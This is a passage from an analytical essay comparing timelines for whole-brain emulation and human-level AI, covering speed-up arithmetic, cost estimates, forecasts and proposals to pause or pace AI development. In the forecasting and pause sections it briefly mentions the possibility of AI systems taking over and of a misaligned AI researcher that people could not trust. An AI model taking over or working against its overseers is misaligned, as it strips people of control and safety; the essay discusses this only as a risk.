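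Past progress in algorithms may therefore have depended heavily on training runs getting larger, and it might slow down if they stopped growing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs, and that they would look for other kinds if the supply of chips were fixed.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small. Companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. If training compute grows fivefold in a year, it grows only about 1.5-fold in three months, so little of the measured gain can come from the larger scale. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress and asks them to publish the data.

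Even people who expect an explosion think chips matter a great deal. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the explosion by a year. The company in its example starts at 64%, and by Greenblatt's formula, cutting that share to 15% would roughly halve the pace of research.

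### Feedback within neuroscience

The growth equation also applies to neuroscience, with A as the amount of brain that researchers can map or record for a given effort. But finishing one brain map does not supply the effort needed to trace the next. More effort mostly has to come from outside, as money, people, microscopes and AI tools, so η is close to zero. Progress then accelerates by itself only if β is negative, meaning that each advance makes the next one easier.

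Compounding speed-ups would be unusual. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Nobody seems to have made the same estimate for brain mapping. The cost of tracing a neuron fell 165-fold over about 40 years, an average of 12% a year, and the bandwidth of neural recording has grown by about a third a year since 2008. Recording sped up when optical methods arrived, but the glowing proteins and microscopes came from chemistry and optics, not from earlier recordings.

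Tracing is a partial exception, because corrected maps can be used to train better tracing software. Autoproof was trained on proofreaders' past decisions, and synthetic neurons modelled on corrected axons cut PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4%. Ten improvements of that size in a row would cut errors by 36% and make proofreading about 1.6 times as fast, if proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors.

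This loop can bring only limited savings, because most of the cost of mapping a mouse brain would remain even if proofreading were free. As proofreading gets cheaper, each further improvement to the software saves less, just as returns diminish during a growth spurt in AI.

Cheaper instruments create a second loop. They produce more data, and models trained on that data can help researchers get more out of the next experiment. For example, Wang and colleagues' shared core cut the recording time needed from each new mouse. But the returns diminish quickly, as extra recording sessions improved OmniMouse's forecasts only slightly.

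A stronger loop might start if researchers learned to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, because each new map could then replace some recordings. A validated mouse emulation would go further by replacing live mice in some experiments, which would remove part of the serial time. But researchers have to do most of the slow work before they get either benefit.

The length of the cycle matters as well as its strength. Suppose each round of work makes the next one 20% faster, and that AI developers complete a round every four months while brain mappers take five years. After five years the AI developers have had 15 rounds and work about 15 times as fast, while the brain mappers work 1.2 times as fast. (This keeps the AI rounds at four months. If they got shorter, the gap would be larger.)

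AI companies can also use revenue from their models to fund more research. That revenue has grown around threefold a year, though investors still pay for much of the companies' spending. Emulation researchers have almost nothing to sell until late in the process. Falling costs might persuade a funder to pay for a mouse connectome, but that would be a one-time decision, and the finished map would not bring in money for the next one.

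### Five years of constant or growing speed-ups

Neuroscience benefits from compounding in AI development, because the AI tools neuroscientists use get better too. To see how much this helps, suppose AI tools initially speed up AI development as a whole by a factor of 1.6 and neuroscience as a whole by a factor of 1.2. In the first scenario, both speed-ups stay constant. In the second, the speed-up in AI development grows by 50% a year, while neuroscience's tools get 50% faster each year but help with only 30% of the work. The table shows each field's total progress in each scenario, measured in years of work at the pace without AI tools.

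| After | AI development, constant | AI development, growing | Neuroscience, constant | Neuroscience, better tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 years | 4.8 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 4 years | 6.4 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| 5 years | 8.0 | 21.1 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

With constant speed-ups, AI development gets through 1.3 times as much work as neuroscience in five years. If both fields' tools keep improving, AI development gets through 3.2 times as much, and by the fifth year its speed-up is about 5.9 times that of neuroscience. The improvement in tools adds 13 years' worth of progress to AI development but only half a year's worth to neuroscience, because 70% of neuroscience work still takes as long as before.

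The 50% growth rate is invented, but it is slower than the recent trend in Lifland and colleagues' figures. They consider a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, and at that rate the speed-up would double every year. If AI development is below the threshold, growth that fast can't last without ever more chips and people. The neuroscience figures depend mainly on the assumption that tools can help with 30% of the work. If they could help with 80%, starting from the same speed-up of 1.2, neuroscience would get through about 10.5 years of work instead of 6.5.

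## What the difference means for building emulations first

Without AI tools, emulation would take E years and human-level de novo AI would take A years. If the tools speed up work on emulation by a factor of e and work on de novo AI by a factor of a, emulation finishes first only if e/a is greater than E/A. In an invented example, E is 40, A is 6 and a is 2. De novo AI then arrives in three years, so emulation finishes first only if the tools make neuroscience more than 13 times as fast.

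Equal speed-ups narrow the gap in years but don't change which comes first. If the tools make both programmes twice as fast, emulation takes 20 years and AI takes three, so the gap shrinks from 34 years to 17. If they make both ten times as fast, it shrinks to 3.4 years. A shorter gap would make it easier for people to hold AI back until emulation caught up.

The condition gets harder to meet if the speed-up in AI development grows. If a is 2 in the first year, 3 in the second and 4.5 in the third, AI developers finish their six years of work in 2.2 years, and neuroscience needs an average speed-up of 18.

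Serial time makes it even harder to build emulations first. Suppose that two of emulation's 40 years are waits that nothing can shorten. If AI is three years away, the other 38 years of work have to fit into one year, which takes a 38-fold speed-up. If the waits add up to three years, no tool can speed up the remaining work enough for emulation to arrive before AI.

### Dates for emulation and for AI

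Schons thinks an accurate, well-tested emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, could arrive in the next three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, the first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s and the first human one by the late 2040s. These dates are optimistic, and by Schons's own error bars, the mouse emulation could easily take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

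The budget for a human emulation may also be optimistic. Schons expects the whole emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, but estimates, by extrapolating from current costs, that the first human wiring map alone would cost about a hundred billion. Mapping would have to get several times cheaper to fit that budget.

Schons was sceptical that recent progress in AI should bring the dates forward. The work has dozens of interdependent steps, any of which can fail. If each of 20 steps had a 90% chance of working first time, the chance of all 20 doing so would be only 12%, and faster data analysis alone would not raise that figure. The work also depends on manual skills that take years to learn.

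Forecasts for AI disagree widely. Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. One of their simpler methods extrapolates the productivity gains that human AI researchers report. It gives a date of mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher, but they warn that the reported gains may be too high.

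*Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's findings at Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Many people remain sceptical of such short forecasts, and Kwa's model puts near-complete automation of AI research in 2032.

These dates already allow for AI tools, so none of them gives E or A directly. The AI forecasters assume that tools will help developers, and Schons counts PATHFINDER. This makes the dates simpler to compare side by side. The table shows how much faster neuroscience would have to move than Schons expects if emulation is to tie with AI. It counts from the end of 2026 and treats the late 2040s as 2048.

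| Human-level AI arrives at the end of | Years left | Emulation otherwise due in 2048 | Due in 2068 | Due in 2098 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 22 times | 42 times | 72 times |
| 2030 | 4 | 5.5 times | 10.5 times | 18 times |
| 2032 | 6 | 3.7 times | 7 times | 12 times |
| 2040 | 14 | 1.6 times | 3 times | 5.1 times |
| 2050 | 24 | none needed | 1.8 times | 3 times |

AI tools have helped the mouse wiring map more than any other part of emulation, but the estimated time to complete it has fallen only from Wellcome's 17 years to Schons's estimate of about five. That is 3.4 times as fast, and Schons's dates already include the speedup. Emulation therefore has almost no chance of coming first if human-level AI arrives by 2030, and very little if it arrives by 2032. On some forecasts a fly emulation might still come first, but it would lack the human values and judgement that the strategy's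 supporters want.

### Whether an emulation would be much use

Critics of the strategy also doubt that a human emulation would do much for AI safety even if somebody built one early. It would be expensive to run. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest digital neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs. At $3 an hour each, that is $60,000 an hour for one emulated person, 400 times the $150 an hour at which METR valued the NanoGPT contestants' time. A company with that many chips could run many AI systems on them instead.

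An emulation might also be slow. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 GPUs at 1/120 of biological speed. Salamon's four thousand years of thinking during a four-year lead would require emulations a thousand times faster than people, which is 120,000 times faster than the Fudan simulation. Extra chips would not easily make up the difference, because the delay came mainly from GPUs waiting for data from one another.

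An emulation must also be accurate. A small dose of a drug can change someone's judgement, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for its synapses might not think like the original person. If its synapses never changed, it could not learn, and would be useless for research on AI safety that takes months.

Cheaper chips and more efficient programs could lower the cost of running emulations. Studying a single emulation as a working example of human values would also take far less computing than running emulated workers. But researchers can already study living people, and the emulation would still have to arrive before AI developers made their most important decisions. If human-level AI is likely within a few years, it would be hard to justify spending a billion dollars on emulation for AI safety alone. Schons now puts more weight on other benefits, such as mental health research, which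 don't depend on whether emulation arrives before human-level AI.

### What finished wiring maps could change

Some people who worry about AI are still enthusiastic about connectomes. They start from the pessimistic premise that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it would also understand how it learns. Building new AI on the same principles would then be easier than copying a particular person, so somebody would probably build the AI first.

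But if complete human connectomes were already stored when researchers worked out how the brain learns, the emulation team would not have to begin years of scanning. It might finish almost as soon as the builders of brain-like AI, and with secrecy and luck it could have a year or two in which emulations were the only human-level minds on computers. In this scenario both programmes are waiting for the same discovery, so the ratio of speed-ups matters less than how much work each has left afterwards.

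A connectome is also supposed to be fairly safe to publish, because it mostly records what a brain has learned, much as a trained network's parameters do, and only indirectly how the brain learned it. It could reveal more about the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep regions whose many small, specialised circuits are thought to produce drives such as hunger and perhaps compassion. A copy with the wrong drives could be as clever as the original person but lack their concern for others, and emulation would then lose its main attraction.

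The argument's main weakness is that it assumes a race with brain-like AI, whereas the short forecasts above are mostly about successors to today's language models, which can be built without understanding the cortex. If those successors reach human level on their own, the connectomes will come too late. The argument therefore appeals mainly to people who expect language models to stop improving before that point, and the past year has made that harder to believe. Even a complete connectome also leaves out much that an emulation may need.

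### How partial success could help AI developers

Opponents of emulation research think it could make matters worse. An emulation needs many components, such as models of single cells, rules for how synapses change and the circuits behind basic drives. Researchers will get some of them right long before the rest. An AI company could take a good model of a mouse's cortex, make it much larger and train it further, without caring whether the result had a mouse's drives or a human's. On this view, the research could become dangerous at any point before an emulation is finished, which is when nearly all of the safety benefit comes.

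Machine learning makes the problem worse. A team that can't measure how synapses change over a week might train a substitute for those changes until the model performs well. The model would then be more capable but less like a brain, so there would be less reason to trust it.

Two supporters of emulation have made arguments that support this fear. Schons lists discovering nature's computational solutions, for use elsewhere, among the benefits of emulation. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) recommends emulation partly as a source of ideas for AI. Koene starts from Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AI is getting a one-time boost from rapidly growing spending and specialised chips. Aschenbrenner expected about five tenfold increases in effective computing power in four years, then much slower growth after the early 2030s. Koene argues that if human-level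 AI has not arrived by the time a cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion, developers will need new algorithms, which may have to come from the brain.

Emulation has the best chance of coming first if AI progress stalls, because A becomes large. But a stall is also when AI developers would most want to borrow from neuroscience. Suppose a stalled AI industry needs 30 more years and emulation needs 25. After 15 years, a working model of mouse cortex reveals a way of learning that halves the time AI developers still need. They now finish after 22.5 years, ahead of emulation, which would have come first if its results had stayed secret.

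The danger seems small at present. Modern AI has taken little from recent neuroscience, and in models of neural activity, ideas have mostly passed from AI to neuroscience. AI companies are improving their models quickly without brain data, so another $100 million for emulation is unlikely to change A much. The objection would become more serious if progress in language models stopped, or if governments restricted ordinary AI research but not neuroscience. Secrecy would be a poor safeguard, since a project lasting decades would need hundreds of specialists, any of whom might leave for an AI company.

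### Making neuroscience faster

Money is the most direct way to speed up emulation, because so much of the work can run in parallel. Schons would spend the first $100 million on a single production line that records and maps the brains of many flies or young fish. The zebrafish dataset with both activity and wiring has cost more than $10 million since 2019. At that price, $100 million would buy fewer than ten more, though later ones should be much cheaper. By comparing several animals, researchers could test which measurements make an emulation more accurate.

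But Schons's dates, including 2048, already assume that somebody provides the money, and they would slip without it. Public funding is on a slower schedule than most AI forecasts. A programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure to map a whole one by 2033.

Tools made only for neuroscience improve the ratio more than general ones do. A tracing program that made neuroscience as a whole 1.5 times as fast would raise e/a by half, while a coding agent that helped both programmes equally would not change it. Under Amdahl's law, tools would have to cover at least 92.5% of the work to speed up the invented 40-year programme 13-fold, even if they did their share instantly. The best target is therefore probably the work that now requires a living animal. Schons considers methods for inferring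 a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules surprisingly underexplored, and thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show how much data a mammal would need.

Starting slow experiments early helps in a different way, by removing waits from the end of the programme. In the example with two years of unavoidable waiting and AI three years away, the rest of the work had to go 38 times as fast. If laboratories had finished the waiting beforehand, they would have all three years for the other work, which would need to go only 12.7 times as fast. Researchers could begin long recordings of animals as they learn, or build microscopes before they have a brain ready to scan. They can't start early on experiments whose design depends on earlier results, and some of their early measurements would turn out to be of the wrong thing.

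### Slowing AI down

The remaining option is to slow AI development. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company said that it wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

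Postponing the training run delays AI in general much less. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project modelled a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, but thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep improving algorithms with the models they have, and the postponed run can use what they learn.

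Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Both waiting periods would apply to each new model. The first three rows of the table give Lifland's estimates for these measures, and the last gives Larsen and Dean's for a limit on computing.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
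|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher; automation of nearly all white-collar work | 2 weeks; 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | The same two milestones | about 2 months; 3.5–5 months |
| Capabilities research limited to 15% of computing power | Intelligence explosion | about 1 year |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found similar effects on the arrival of superintelligence. In their results, a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effects are modest because researchers keep using the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These figures all come from one forecasting group or its model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

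Emulation would need a far longer delay. If human-level AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, people would have to hold it back for 21 years to reach even Schons's optimistic date, or for ten if neuroscience went twice as fast as Schons expects. If emulation took 20 years longer than the optimistic date implies, the delay would have to be 41 years, or 20 with neuroscience at double speed.

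Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. This delay could give emulation enough time if neuroscience went 1.6 times as fast as Schons's optimistic schedule, although human-level AI might still arrive some years before superintelligence. The plan is meant to give the world time to prepare, and researchers could use that time to develop emulations, but they could also use it to work out how to align de novo AI.

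A pause that long would need an international agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, which probably requires a deal with China. American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States would lose its lead if it stopped for ten years on its own.

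Any agreement might also collapse. If the chance of collapse were 5% a year, a pause would have a 34% chance of lasting 21 years and a 60% chance of lasting ten. Doubling the pace of neuroscience would therefore add 26 percentage points to emulation's chance of finishing in time. If the chance of collapse were 50% a year, the same doubling would add only about a tenth of a point. Spending on emulation therefore does the most for AI safety if governments agree to a long pause that could fail but is unlikely to fail quickly.

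A shorter pause might be enough if it began after human-level AI arrived. The AI could then analyze the data and design the experiments, and on very optimistic assumptions a human emulation would take 6 to 12 months. That fits within the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean estimate for their limit on computing, but it leaves no time to recover from a failed experiment. Starting the pause that late would also abandon the original strategy of having emulations before anyone had to rely on human-level de novo AI. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so people would have reason to distrust the AI building the emulations meant to protect them from it.

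### Whether neuroscience would keep its tools

A pause in AI development need not take AI tools away from scientists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but preserve access to current, safe applications. Larsen and Dean's plan could make tools easier to get. In one illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%.

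The tools would improve more slowly, or not at all. This might slow neuroscience only a little. In the earlier five-year example, in which tools could help with 30% of the work, continual improvement added only half a year's worth of progress. But if tools could help with 80%, neuroscience would lose four and a half years' worth if they stopped improving. Neuroscientists could presumably still train small models of their own, such as tracing programs, since these take far less computing than a leading language model.

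The restrictions on research could hinder emulation more than the loss of better tools. If a working model of mouse cortex could help someone build powerful AI, as opponents of emulation research fear, governments enforcing the pause would have a reason to restrict the later stages of emulation too.
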